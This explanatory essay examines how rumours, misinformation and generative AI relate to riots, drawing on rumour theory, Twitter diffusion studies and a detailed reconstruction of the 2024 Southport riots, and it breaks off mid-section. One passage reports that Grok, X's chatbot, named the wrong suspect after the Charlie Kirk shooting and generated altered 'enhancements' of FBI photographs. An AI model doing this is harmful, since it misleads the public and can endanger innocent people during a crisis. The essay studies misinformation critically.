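# False Claims, Generative AI and the Outbreak of Riots

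## How rumours spread in a crisis, and how one could lead to a riot

Riots often begin within days of a shocking event, such as a killing or an arrest, and some of what people tell one another about the event in the first hours is wrong. Since 2024, false claims have spread quickly online before several riots. The best-known case is England in the summer of 2024, when a false name for the attacker circulated after the murder of three children in Southport and a week of riots followed. In the same period, generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, sound and video on request, has made convincing fakes easy to make. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI-related information threats played a significant part, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information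 Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. In *Riot Starter*, the institute's Sam Stockwell (2026) lists terrorist attacks and military confrontations alongside riots as crises of concern, and adds that more people now turn to chatbots for news.

A rumour is a claim that spreads before anyone has confirmed it, and it may turn out true or false. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it knows that it is false. Disinformation is false information spread by people who know it is false. British official usage is slightly narrower, and GLA City Intelligence's *Misinformation and disinformation in London* (2026) uses "misinformation" only for falsehoods that people spread unintentionally. In the first hours after an attack, nobody can tell what a stranger on the internet knew when posting. That is one reason why the University of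 Washington researchers Spiro and Starbird returned to the older word "rumour" in *Rumors Have Rules* (2023), after several years of working with the other two terms. Officials can respond to a claim as a rumour before they know whether it is true or what its author intended, and if it proves correct, they lose less credibility than if they had called it misinformation.

### From a shocking event to a crowd

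When a shocking event leads to a riot, the process starts with an information gap, a period when many people want facts and officials have given few. Some researchers call this an information void. A long one followed the shooting of the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025. Abels, Tuquero and Briceño (2025) reported in *Fact-checking false claims about shooter's identity in Charlie Kirk shooting* that by late afternoon the next day, the authorities had nobody in custody and had released no suspect's name, and that social media users and live television commentators had spread false information in the meantime.

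The first false claim tends to appear early because people can post a guess without checking it, but must wait for the police to confirm facts. ABC News (2025), citing an analysis by two research groups, reported that more than 46,000 posts on X about the Kirk shooting contained the word "trans", and that most of them wrongly guessed that the attacker was transgender. A false claim may be text, miscaptioned footage or synthetic media. Miscaptioned footage is real pictures or video presented as showing another place, time or event. Synthetic media is pictures, sound or video that generative AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do.

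Then people copy the claim. The chain of reshares that starts from one post is a cascade, and a single rumour can have many cascades, since several people may post it independently. Professional journalists copy claims too. After a man stabbed shoppers at Bondi Junction in Sydney in April 2024, social media users named an innocent man as the attacker, and the broadcaster 7 News repeated the falsehood. The claim then returned to social media with some added authority from the broadcast. Some of the accounts that had spread it later deleted their posts and apologised for having trusted the mainstream media, according to *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare* (2025).

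While people copy one another, the platform's software ranks posts, deciding which ones to show to which users. The extra reach a post gets from those decisions is called algorithmic amplification. A post that draws many quick replies and shares often ranks higher, so copying and ranking can reinforce each other.

For people to gather, somebody has to name a place and a time, and a claim about who committed a crime contains neither. The call to gather is therefore a separate message, often from a different person, and it can appear in a private group that researchers never see. Whether violence follows depends on how many people turn up, what they want, how the police act, and above all what the town was like beforehand. A trigger is the event or claim after which violence starts, as distinct from the grievances that built up before it. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) warns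 that press reports often present a trigger as "the cause" when it "plays only one, albeit important, part".

The sequence from rumour to riot can stop at any stage. After the Kirk shooting, analysts cited by ABC News found roughly 26,000 posts expressing fear of a civil war or a wish for one. No riot followed, even though the country had an information gap, a false claim, mass copying and open talk of violence.

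### Four questions to ask of each case

Many things have to happen before a false post can lead to a riot, so a riot that follows a rumour is weak evidence that the rumour helped cause it. Four questions help to establish what effect, if any, the rumour had.

1. Did the claim come before the violence?
2. Did those who took part see it and believe it?
3. Would the violence have happened without it?
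4. Did AI add anything that an ordinary falsehood would not have?

The order of events is the easiest thing to establish, because posts, emergency calls and police logs are all timestamped. The comparison has to be made town by town, however, since disorder may start in some towns before a claim appears and in others after it.

Belief in a rumour is harder to establish. The best evidence would come from the people who were there, through messages on phones that police seized, interviews and statements in court, but each of these has its weakness. A defendant who hopes for a shorter sentence has a reason to say that a rumour misled him, and a person who shared a false story may not have cared whether it was true. Belief also does not necessarily lead to harm. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* gives the example of Hong Kong, where many people believed false claims in 2026 about the health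 benefits of unpasteurised milk. Little harm could result because nobody can buy such milk in the city.

Nobody can observe whether the violence would have happened without the false claim, so the evidence has to come from comparison. Researchers can compare the riot with a similar event in which the false claim never took hold. After a car injured people at a parade in Liverpool in 2025, for instance, Merseyside Police quickly described the suspect as a 53-year-old white British man. Researchers credited this statement with helping to prevent unrest, according to *Community leaders can help curb false claims online after attacks in UK*. Researchers can also use natural experiments, in which chance exposed one area to more online claims than another. Two events always differ in more than the rumour, so a single pair of cases can only suggest an answer.

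To judge whether AI contributed to a riot, we need evidence that AI made or spread the material and that a falsehood that was easier to make would have done less. Provenance data, which is information attached to a file or hidden in it that records how it was made, can help with the first but not the second. CBS News identified ten posts in which Grok, the chatbot built into X, named the wrong suspect in the hours after the Kirk shooting, before the authorities had released the real name. Any user could have supplied a wrong name, but Grok also generated altered "enhancements" of photographs that the FBI had published, and those would have taken a person some skill and time. AI may matter even when every picture is real, because once people know that fakes are common, someone can gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

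Public discussion usually focuses on a different number, the count of views. In a letter of October 2024, quoted at length in *Spatial and temporal analysis of political violence in the United States* (2025), the head of the British communications regulator Ofcom wrote that posts about Southport from high-profile accounts had "reached millions of users". A figure like this does not answer any of the four questions. It does not show when the views came, and because people go online to find out what started a riot, much of a post's audience may see it after the violence. It also does not show where the viewers live, whether they believed what they read, or whether any of them left the house. Counts of mentions have similar limits. The innocent man whom social media users blamed for the Bondi Junction attack was mentioned 72,000 times, and many of those mentions came from people trying to clear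 his name.

### Why people pass rumours on

Much of the theory behind these questions dates from the Second World War and the twenty years after it. In the 1940s two American psychologists, Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, put forward what became known as the basic law of rumour:

R ∼ i × a

Here R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. Because i and a are multiplied, a rumour needs both. A very important event should produce little rumour if everyone already has the facts, and so should a mystery that nobody cares about. An attack on children by someone the police have not named is both very important to people in the town and highly ambiguous.

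The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in an encyclopedia entry titled *Rumor*, pointed out that nobody had ever demonstrated the precise relationship stated in the formula, though it did identify the important variables. Shibutani's deeper disagreement with Allport and Postman was about what a rumour is. In their laboratory experiments, one person described a picture to a second, who repeated the description to a third, and so on. The accounts grew shorter, kept a few striking details and shifted towards what the tellers already assumed. On that evidence, a rumour is a true report distorted by bad memory and careless listening.

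Some studies outside the laboratory found that rumours stayed accurate or became more so as they spread. Shibutani cites work on American soldiers in the South Pacific, among whom many reports became more accurate as they travelled, because men in danger checked what they heard and stopped listening to those who had been wrong before. In another study, researchers planted a rumour in a girls' school and found no distortion. Shibutani concluded that rumour is a form of group problem solving, and titled the resulting book *Improvised News*. When people want more news than official channels supply, they turn to one another. They piece together the information they have, interpret it based on what they take for granted, and settle on the version that seems most plausible. For example, the German soldiers who invaded Belgium in the First World War had expected no resistance. When they met some,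 they explained it with what they remembered of French irregular fighters in 1870, and rumours spread among them that priests were inciting civilians to murder.

The checking that made the soldiers' reports more accurate works when excitement is mild. But in a catastrophe or a mob, Shibutani wrote, people relax their critical judgement, rumours come to match the prevailing mood, and people act on reports they would question at another time. Once some people act on a rumour, others who see them find it more credible. For example, a newcomer who sees a crowd outside a building takes it as evidence that something happened there.

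Shibutani thought that official denials usually fail, because a rumour that has grown at all was already plausible to those who hold it, and that censorship only raises the demand for unofficial news. Spiro and Starbird describe a case in which denials worked. In the spring of 1954 residents of Bellingham, in the American state of Washington, noticed pits in their car windscreens. Within a week people around Seattle, 90 miles away, were finding them too, and many suspected fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. Scientists and local authorities refuted the main theories, and the rumour faded about as quickly as it had begun. Spiro and Starbird attribute this to high trust in those scientists and authorities. If they are right, a denial works on people who trust its source, which is compatible with Shibutani's view that most denials fail. This is a problem for the police after an attack, because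 the people most likely to join a riot may well be those who trust them least.

*New Election, Same Old Story* (2026), a study of American election rumours, restates the conditions for rumour in nearly Shibutani's terms: high demand for information, little of it that people trust, and high stakes for the community where the rumour spreads. *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media* (2026) measures the gap between demand and supply. It uses Google searches and visits to Wikipedia pages to measure demand, and the volume of content on social media and news sites to measure supply, then looks for moments when the two diverged. During the pandemic, such gaps opened as soon as governments began vaccinating, and again when they suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine. This gives some support to the idea that a shock throws supply and demand out of balance. However, the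 data come from a health crisis that lasted years, whereas a gap after a stabbing may matter most in its first two or three hours.

### What Twitter's records show

The English riots of August 2011 left an unusually full record of rumours during disorder. They began in Tottenham, north London, on 6 August, spread to other cities and stopped after five days. Some politicians immediately blamed social media. In *Reading the riots on Twitter*, Procter, Vis and Voss (2013) tested this claim with 2.6 million public tweets from 700,000 accounts, which Twitter provided to the Guardian and its partners. Every tweet carried at least one of 54 hashtags chosen by the Guardian's reporters. Software grouped each original tweet with its retweets, and people read the large groups and coded them as claims, counterclaims, appeals for information and so on. At least two people coded each item, and they agreed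 89 to 96 per cent of the time on the rumours.

One of the seven rumours the researchers followed in detail was that rioters were attacking Birmingham Children's Hospital. At 19:03 on 8 August a user wrote that police were moving to protect the hospital from a group of hooded people, and 53 others passed it on. A version posted at 19:31, in which the rioters were heading for the hospital, got 146 retweets, the most of any. At 19:48 someone reported that his girlfriend had just rung her ward there and found no sign of trouble. Five minutes later another user pointed out that the hospital faces the city's central police station, which was a simpler explanation for the police outside. By 20:13 people were citing a local radio station and the chief medical officer, and within two hours of the first tweet the denials were dominant. More than 24 hours passed before any mainstream news organisation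 tweeted a report that came from the local police.

All seven rumours took a similar course. Someone reports an incident, and others repeat it, reword it and add what looks like evidence. Sceptics then challenge it with arguments or new facts. A consensus forms, although latecomers may find the original tweet and start again. The evidence was sometimes fake. Users shared a picture of the London Eye, the big wheel on the Thames, in flames, and others soon identified it as Photoshopped. Fifteen years later, *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* lists a widely shared, AI-generated false claim of an attack on a hospital in Birmingham. The story had hardly changed, which is a reason to ask in each case what generative AI contributed.

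In the 2011 study, Procter and colleagues said only that the tweets in their collection served overwhelmingly more positive ends than inciting unlawful acts, and they noted that courts had convicted people of using social media for such incitement. The study nevertheless became known for clearing Twitter of blame, as in the University of St Andrews' *Scottish computer expertise proves Twitter innocent in English riots*. The collection left out relevant tweets that lacked the chosen hashtags, as well as all private messages, where one would expect to find much of the organising. The hospital rumour appeared on the third day of the riots, so it cannot have started them, and tweets cannot show whether it drew anyone onto the streets or kept anyone at home.

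The collection contains one well-documented call to gather, which was for a clean-up. At 22:41 on 8 August a user with 266 followers asked whether people could organise one through social media. An hour and a quarter later another account posted a list of meeting places and times across London, and more than 1,700 people passed it on. Before five the next morning, about six hours after the first post, a celebrity with 1.6 million followers had shared a link to a website with the details, which 7,320 people retweeted. A call to riot could spread in the same way, though its organisers would have more reason to keep it private.

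*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), the next large study, undercut much of the reassurance that Procter and colleagues had found in Twitter's capacity to correct itself. The researchers collected every Twitter cascade between 2006 and 2017 that concerned a story investigated by at least one of six fact-checking organisations. There were about 126,000 cascades, in which some 3 million people had tweeted more than 4.5 million times. The researchers measured each cascade's size (how many users took part), depth (the number of steps from the first tweet to the furthest retweet), greatest breadth at any one step, and speed.

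False stories outperformed true ones on every measure of spread. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people and twenty times as long to reach a chain of ten retweets. The people who spread false stories had fewer followers and had been on Twitter for less time than those who spread true ones, so the size of their audiences could not explain the gap. After controlling for such differences, false stories were still 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted. Automated accounts sped up both kinds about equally. Vosoughi and colleagues suggested novelty as a reason, since false stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days and drew replies that expressed more surprise and disgust.

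Fact-checkers choose what to check and may pick false stories that have already spread far, which could skew the results. To check for this, three students judged a further 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had reviewed, and the pattern held.

Another criticism, about how to interpret the result, has held up better. A cascade that involves more people will usually also be deeper and broader. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander's *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) therefore compared true and false cascades of the same size, and the differences in shape vanished. Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) explains that if a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart by the pattern of sharing. False stories were still more infectious, meaning that they passed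 more readily from one person to the next, and this accounts for the other differences.

Falsehoods do not travel in unusually long chains of shares, so a platform cannot use long chains as a warning sign. A rule against long chains, or against accounts with huge followings, slows true and false news alike. Ugander preferred measures that make each person less likely to share a falsehood, such as a prompt to think about accuracy first. The objection to blunt measures seems weaker in a crisis. Slowing all news for a year would be intolerable, but slowing all resharing of posts about one stabbing for one evening might be acceptable, provided that real warnings still get through.

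The platform in these studies has since changed. For most of the years between 2006 and 2017, Twitter showed the newest posts first, whereas its successor, X, uses software to rank them. The figures also cover all kinds of news. Politics was the largest category, and falsehood had a smaller advantage in news about terrorism and natural disasters than in political news. Later work on similar data suggests that falsehood itself is less decisive. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, found that emotional wording explained part of the difference between true and false cascades. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, studied why stories come back after dying down. They counted peaks of activity at least a week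 apart in about 2 million tweets on 123 fact-checked stories. Ambiguous stories, which fact-checkers rate as partly true, returned more often than clear ones. A statistical model based on ambiguity alone was 6.6 times as likely as one based on falsehood alone.

The best model in the 2025 study explained less than 7 per cent of the variation between stories, and it covers weeks and months, not the first evening. Nobody has yet repeated the 2018 measurements on a set of riots, under today's ranking software and with private groups included.

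### The arithmetic of the first hours

An invented example shows why a small difference in infectiousness matters so much. Suppose that 100 people share a false claim at six in the evening, and that each share leads to 1.5 new shares in the next 20 minutes and then to no more. The first 100 produce 150, the 150 produce 225, and so on. Four hours hold twelve such rounds, and the total by ten o'clock is

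100 × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + … + 1.5¹²) ≈ 38,700.

If each share leads to 1.2 new ones instead of 1.5, the total falls to about 4,850 shares. Cutting the rate by a fifth reduces the total by seven eighths because the cut applies again in every round. If the rate drops below one, the cascade dies out by itself. At a rate of 0.9, it would never pass 1,000 shares, however long it ran. Making people somewhat less likely to share a rumour is therefore enough to contain it, without stopping everyone from sharing, if that happens soon.

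We can work out how soon from the same figures. Suppose that partway through the evening the rate falls from 1.5 to 1.2, perhaps because of a clear police statement or a change in how the platform ranks posts.

| When the rate falls from 1.5 to 1.2 | Total shares after four hours |
|---|---|
| At the start | 4,850 |
| After one hour | 9,240 |
| After two hours | 16,790 |
| After three hours | 28,130 |
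| Never | 38,720 |

Removing posts also prevents more shares when it is done early. If moderators delete 50 of the first 100 posts before anyone has copied them, they halve the final total, preventing more than 19,000 shares. Deleting 50 of the newest posts at nine o'clock prevents about 400.

A late correction is at an even greater disadvantage because it also has to spread. If the police publish the true facts at nine o'clock, and their statement starts with 100 shares and spreads as fast as the rumour did, it will have about 810 shares by ten, compared with 38,700 for the false claim. If the findings of Vosoughi and colleagues hold, it will spread more slowly than that. Even if the correction stopped all further sharing at ten, people would already have seen the false claim, and some may have gone out by then.

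Real cascades are less regular. People run out of friends who have not heard the story, and most posts are never shared. Most importantly, one person can reach many more than one or two others at once. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, an analysis of a billion chains of sharing on Twitter, found that popular items regularly grow through a mixture of large broadcasts and person-to-person chains, and that the broadcasts usually account for more of the structure than the word "viral" suggests. One account with a million followers can add in a minute what the invented example takes two hours to build up. Acting early is still important, but the deadline is when the first very large account shares the claim. That may happen 20 minutes after the event or not at all.

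## Southport, 2024: a false name and a week of riots

On Monday 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old boy entered a Taylor Swift-themed dance class in Southport, a seaside town north of Liverpool, and stabbed several children and two adults. Three girls died. The attacker was born in Cardiff to Rwandan parents who were not Muslims. By the following evening, many people had read the false claim that he was a Muslim asylum seeker called Ali Al-Shakati, and a crowd was throwing bricks at the town's mosque. Riots then broke out elsewhere in England and in Belfast, and lasted about a week.

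### From the attack to the first riot

The attack began at about 11:45 a.m. About two hours later, an X account then called Europe Invasion stated as fact, with no source, that the attacker was a "Muslim immigrant". The post eventually reached millions. The timing comes from *How Platform Design Amplified Misinformation in the Southport Attack Aftermath*, a reconstruction by Dsouza, an open-source investigator who, with others, captured some of the posts almost as they appeared. If a correction must come before an account with a very large reach first shares the rumour, the deadline at Southport had passed by about 2 p.m.

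About three hours after the attack, a man who said he was the parent of two children at the class wrote on LinkedIn that the attacker was a migrant and that Britain should close its borders completely. Screenshots of the post soon reached X. At 16:23 UPUK News, an account of Indian origin with few followers, cited it as confirmation that the attacker was a migrant. The UPUK News post reached hundreds of thousands of people. Dsouza thinks its hashtags may explain this, because they showed the post to anyone searching for news about Southport.

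None of these posts named the attacker. A name appeared at 16:49, when the owner of the X account Artemisfornow shared the LinkedIn screenshot and added some details, according to Loucaides's *Inside the far-right disinformation networks that fuelled the UK riots*. She wrote that the attacker was Ali Al-Shakati, an asylum seeker who had come by boat the year before, was known to Liverpool's mental health services and was on an "MI6 watch list". *From rumours to riots* (2024), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, noted that MI5, not MI6, handles domestic terrorism. The account's owner later deleted the post and told the Daily Mail that she had not been the first to share the name, but the accounts she pointed to had all posted it after she did, according to Dsouza. It remains unclear where the name came from.

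An hour later, a website called Channel3 Now published the name in what looked like a news report, with the headline that police had arrested "17-year-old Ali Al-Shakati". Logically Facts (2024), a fact-checking organisation, gives the time as 16:50 UTC, which was 17:50 in Britain, and Dsouza puts it at about 18:01. The website therefore had about an hour in which to copy the name from the Artemisfornow post. A reader who mistakes 16:50 for British time would see a gap of only one minute and might conclude that both drew on the same earlier source. Channel3 Now's X account had fewer than 3,500 followers, but End Wokeness, an account with 2.8 million, cited the article, and X listed the false name among its "Trending in the UK" topics.

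Merseyside Police announced at midday on Tuesday 30 July that the name was wrong, about 19 hours after it first appeared. By 15:00, ISD had counted more than 30,000 mentions of the name on X, from over 18,000 accounts. Far-right networks were by then advertising a protest that evening on St Luke's Road, where the Southport mosque stands, next to the scene of the attack. Just after 17:30, Nigel Farage, a member of Parliament and leader of the Reform UK party, posted a video in which he wondered whether "the truth was being withheld".

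Residents held a vigil for the victims that evening, while another crowd at the mosque threw bricks and rocks, fought the police and set fire to a police van. Loucaides puts the number of injured officers at 39, while ISD reported more than 50 the day after the riot. Someone streamed the riot live on YouTube, where commenters cheered it on, and the stream had nearly 200,000 views 16 hours later.

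### What the police could say

Police in England do not normally name a suspect before charging him. The Southport suspect was also 17, so reporting restrictions protected his identity. Contempt of court law further limited what the police could say. After an arrest, anyone who publishes material that creates a substantial risk of serious prejudice to the trial may be in contempt, and a force that says too much about a suspect's beliefs or motives could damage its own case. Newspapers and broadcasters faced the same limits. ISD found it less clear whether members of the public, or the platforms they used, had any duty to withhold a young suspect's name.

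Within these limits, the police did publish two useful facts. Full Fact's *What role did misinformation play in riots after the Southport stabbings?* (2024) records that an earlier statement had already given the suspect's birthplace as Cardiff, which was enough to refute the small-boat story for anyone who saw the statement and trusted it. The midday statement then said that the circulating name was false, without giving the real one, and asked people not to speculate.

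On Thursday 1 August, a crown court judge allowed the suspect to be named as Axel Rudakubana. The judge reasoned that anonymity would do little to protect the suspect or his family, since he would turn 18 the following week, and that maintaining it would let mischief-makers "continue to spread misinformation in a vacuum". By then people had rioted in Southport and fought the police in London and Hartlepool.

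Correcting the name did not stop the violence, partly because the claim that a Muslim migrant had attacked the children was posted three hours before the name and did not depend on it. Someone who learned at midday on Tuesday that there was no Ali Al-Shakati could still believe that a Muslim migrant was responsible. The attacker's birth in Cardiff ruled out a recent arrival by boat, but it did not rule out a Muslim or migrant family. His family had in fact migrated to Britain.

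Many people may also have missed the correction. ISD found that at around nine on the evening of the riot, about nine hours after the police statement, TikTok was still suggesting "Ali al-Shakati arrested in Southport" to people searching for the town. Others saw the correction and distrusted it. Five hours after the statement, Farage asked whether the authorities were hiding something, a question they could not easily settle with any statement. Loucaides reports that after the court released the real name, some people decided that it was part of an elaborate cover-up. Given Shibutani's view of denials, one would expect this reaction among people who already had little trust in the police.

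### Who profited from the story

Channel3 Now looked like a local television station's website, but its articles had no bylines and its pages were full of advertisements. Logically Facts found that the site was registered in June 2023. It was called Fox3 Now until the American company Fox sued over the domain names, and court records from that case pointed to two people in Pakistan. Two weeks before Southport, the site had also falsely identified the man who shot at Donald Trump in Pennsylvania as Chinese.

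The Southport article mixed the invented name with genuine police statements and facts from real reporters, which made it more convincing. The site removed the name from the text on 30 July but left it in the article's web address, and apologised on 31 July. On 2 August it posted what it called a picture of the suspect as an adult, but the man pictured was a TikTok influencer, who had to put out a statement. Dsouza found that the site used a company that offers tools for generating whole articles by AI, and the Telegraph reported that some of the site's material seemed to be other outlets' news "repackaged using AI". Neither finding establishes that AI wrote this article, and a person working from the X post could have put it together in an hour.

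Europe Invasion was a similar business. Dsouza found that it began as a Turkish-language account posting trivial content to attract attention, and that its owners deleted the old posts and relaunched it in early 2024 with hostile material about migrants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT traced it to a Turkish couple in Dubai. Its owners used the account to boast about their share of X's advertising revenue, which depends on how much attention posts attract.

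Advertising money explains most of what these publishers did, although some people at first suspected foreign governments. The prime minister's spokesperson said there had been bot activity, which state actors may have amplified. Logically, the parent company of Logically Facts, noticed old Russian-language motor-racing videos on Channel3 Now's YouTube channel, and the Russian state outlets RT and TASS cited the article. But the channel may simply have changed hands, as such accounts often do, and Loucaides calls the evidence of covert state involvement "meagre". The advertising motive also makes it hard to say whether the publishers spread misinformation or disinformation, because publishers who copy whatever is popular may never check whether it is true.

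### Counting the audience

Several figures exist for the reach of the false story, and they measure very different things. *Fanning the Flames* (Shah, 2024) reports the largest, a count by Marc Owen Jones, an academic who studies disinformation.

| Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 27 million impressions | Posts stating or speculating that the attacker was a Muslim, migrant, refugee or foreigner, by 30 July | Shah |
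| Nearly 2 million views | Posts linking to the Channel3 Now article, before their removal | Logically Facts |
| 1.4 million views | One post on X with the false name, by 31 July | ISD |
| 30,000 mentions | Uses of the false name on X by 3 p.m. on 30 July | ISD |
| Tens of thousands of views | TikTok videos calling people to the Southport protest, on 30 July | ISD |

An impression is one appearance of a post on one screen, so somebody who scrolled past ten such posts counts ten times. Jones also included posts that only speculated. As at Bondi Junction, some mentions presumably came from people correcting the name, since the last three hours of the period followed the police statement.

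According to ISD's breakdown, the four most widely shared posts with the false name all came from accounts that regularly published hostile material about Muslims and migrants, and all four mentioned the attacker's supposed religion. Those accounts' regular readers were probably among the easiest people in the country to convince. The TikTok videos have the smallest figure in the table but the closest connection to the riot, because they called on people to come to a particular protest.

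### A place and a time

The call to gather spread through different channels from the false story. Soon after the killings, a user called Stimpy set up a group named Southport Wake Up on Telegram, a messaging app with large groups and light moderation that had long been popular with the far right. According to Loucaides, Stimpy posted racist propaganda and false information about the attack to a fast-growing membership, and the mosque's location circulated in the group. Far-right figures with bigger followings, including a close associate of the activist Tommy Robinson, then passed on the calls for a protest.

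The organisers also worked in public. One TikTok account existed only to promote the protest, with far-right symbols and calls for "mass deportation", and its videos were still up after the violence had started. Telegram users shared screenshots of them. Posts on X used milder imagery but tied the protest directly to the false story. One user with more than 16,000 followers shared a poster for the protest and claimed that uncontrolled migration was killing children. ISD's examples show people using the rumour to recruit for a protest on a particular street on a particular evening, and are the best evidence connecting the rumour to the Southport riot.

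Later in the week, somebody in Southport Wake Up compiled a list of targets, including asylum centres and the offices of immigration lawyers. Other far-right groups copied the list, and it soon spread across the country. According to Shah, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism looked at nine Telegram groups and found links to instructions for arson, making bombs and evading the police.

### The spread and the damage

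On Wednesday 31 July police arrested more than 100 people in central London, where demonstrators chanted "stop the boats" and "save our kids", and eight more in Hartlepool. In Aldershot about 200 people protested outside a hotel that reportedly housed migrants, and a minority threw objects and shouted racial abuse. Violence broke out in Sunderland on Friday 2 August, the day after the court named the suspect. There was also violence in Manchester, Middlesbrough, Portsmouth and Belfast. In Rotherham, in South Yorkshire, a mob tried to set fire to a Holiday Inn that housed asylum seekers. The riots subsided after large numbers of counter-protesters turned out across the country.

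The Children's Commissioner for England, the official who represents children's interests, counted demonstrations in 26 areas of England, only some of which became violent. More than 300 police officers were injured and 54 went into hospital, according to Gulf News' *Watchdog flags UK police failures over anti-immigration riots*. By May 2025 police had made 1,804 arrests and brought 1,071 charges. *Policing Took Action* (2025), a National Police Chiefs' Council statement from the day those figures came out, gives slightly higher totals of 1,840 arrests and 1,103 people charged.

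Rioters typically targeted mosques, immigrants' businesses and accommodation for asylum seekers. These targets closely match the false description of the attacker, while the real attacker had no connection with Southport's mosque or the hotel attacked in Rotherham. But people who already disliked Muslims and asylum seekers would probably have chosen the same targets, whatever they had read that week.

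### Two official explanations

Two public bodies looked into what had happened and appear to disagree. Ofcom, the communications regulator, published its view in the letter of 22 October 2024 that is the source of the "millions of users" figure. Dawes (2024), Ofcom's chief executive, told the government there was a "clear connection" between online activity and the violence on the streets. Some major platforms had carried calls for violent action in Southport and elsewhere. Some messaging services had hosted closed groups, a few with thousands of members, where people stirred up hatred and identified buildings to damage or burn. One analyst told Ofcom that calls to demonstrate at a mosque were circulating in private groups within two hours of the vigil.

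The words "clear connection" come from a heading. Elsewhere in the letter, Dawes wrote more cautiously that illegal content had spread and "appears to have contributed" to the disorder. Ofcom based this on information from technology companies, much of it confidential, and on conversations with the police, government and civil society groups. It did not compare towns or interview rioters. Its remit was to assess how illegal material had spread online, so it had no reason to look for other causes. Its evidence is good enough to show that people used these services to incite and plan violence, but not to estimate how much smaller the riots would have been if they had not.

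The second body was His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces. The home secretary asked it for a rapid review. Its first report, in December 2024, was mainly about how forces mobilised and protected their officers, but it also criticised their failure to understand misinformation, and Gulf News quoted the verdict that social media had "played a massive role". The second report, in May 2025, had a different emphasis. *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, the HMICFRS announcement of the findings, described the causes as complex and said that the speed and volume of online content had "further fuelled" the spread of the riots.

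*Norfolk’s Police and Crime Commissioner (PCC) response to inspections* (2025) summarises the inspectors' second report, whose main reasons for the riots included social deprivation, austerity and the economic downturn, political decisions on migration and asylum, and declining trust in the police. The inspectors contrasted these with two popular explanations, that extremist groups had organised the riots and that deliberate disinformation had caused them. They found no conclusive evidence that any particular group or network had planned the disorder. Most participants lived locally, and most of the incitement came from disaffected individuals, influencers or groups and had little connection to ideology.

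That differed clearly from what officials had believed in the first days. Merseyside Police had blamed supporters of the English Defence League, a far-right organisation that had already disbanded, and said that many of the Southport rioters came from outside the county. The prime minister called the violence "clearly driven by far-right hatred". The difference may partly be one of definition. Andrew Chadwick, a professor of political communication, told Full Fact that "organised far right" had become a problematic term, because loose networks of activists can gather a crowd quickly without a formal structure. A Telegram group set up by a stranger called Stimpy fits that description. It involved some organisation, but an inspector looking for a group that planned the riots might reasonably conclude that there was none. Southport may also have drawn more outsiders than later riots did, because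 it was the first and had the country's attention.

The inspectorate conducted more than 210 interviews with over 330 people and gathered 700 documents and data from police and government agencies. But the people it interviewed came from the police service. Police officers know who was arrested and where they lived, but they are much less able to say whether a closed factory or a false post led someone to take part. The report recommended that forces routinely debrief suspects and offenders after disorder, which suggests that they had not been doing so.

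Poverty and mistrust also fail to explain why the riots happened in that particular week, since England's deprived towns had been deprived for years. The false story does not by itself explain where they happened, because anyone in the country with a phone could read it and most places had no riot. It seems more sensible to say that local conditions help to explain where the riots took place, while something that happened on 29 July or soon afterwards explains when. The findings do not settle whether that was the false story or the murders themselves.

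### What the young people said

The best direct evidence of what some participants were thinking comes from interviews with 14 children charged over the riots, which the Children's Commissioner's staff carried out in November and December 2024. Six of the children were in custody and eight were in the community, according to *The Involvement of Children in the 2024 UK Riots*, a summary by YJLC, a legal centre for young defendants. The Commissioner reported that police had arrested at least 147 children and charged 84 by the end of October.

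Many of the children described a split-second decision. They had gone to see what was happening or had enjoyed the excitement. Some wanted revenge on the police for an earlier encounter. In the foreword to *Children's involvement in the 2024 riots*, Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner, rejected the prevailing view that misinformation, racism or other right-wing influences had drawn the young people in. She wrote that these had "all played a role" but "did not drive the children's actions".

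The exact wording of the finding is weaker than that. Misinformation, racism and right-wing influence did not come up as "the only significant factors" in any of the interviews with the charged children. A boy who had read that a Muslim asylum seeker killed three girls, and who also hated the police and was bored, would fit the finding. The report also acknowledges that the interviews are the children's own accounts, with no evidence from victims, police or parents to check them against. A child who has been in court has good reason to give curiosity rather than racism as an explanation. But being misled by something online would also have been an easy excuse, and it comes up surprisingly little in the interviews.

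The fourteen children are not representative of the more than a thousand people charged, most of whom were adults. Teenagers may be especially likely to join a riot because it is exciting and close to home. But the children's accounts show that a crowd that gathered because of a rumour can include people who came for other reasons. If a false story brings out the first hundred people, the noise and the police vans may attract others who have never heard of Ali Al-Shakati.

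The Justice Gap, a legal affairs magazine, adds that 78 per cent of the children charged were from the north of England, and that children there named poverty and a lack of opportunities as reasons for taking part. The percentage is weak evidence that poverty contributed to the riots, because many of them were in the north and people mostly rioted near home, so most of the accused would have come from there anyway. Testing the effect of deprivation would require comparing poor towns that had riots with equally poor towns that did not.

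### Mapping the far right before the riots

In *City riots fed by transnational and trans-topic web-of-influence*, Verma, Sear and colleagues (2025) looked at the period before the attack to study how riots could break out in so many unconnected cities at nearly the same time. They thought a network of online communities might already have been in place, and they mapped the part of it around Patriotic Alternative, a British white nationalist group that Mark Collett founded in 2019.

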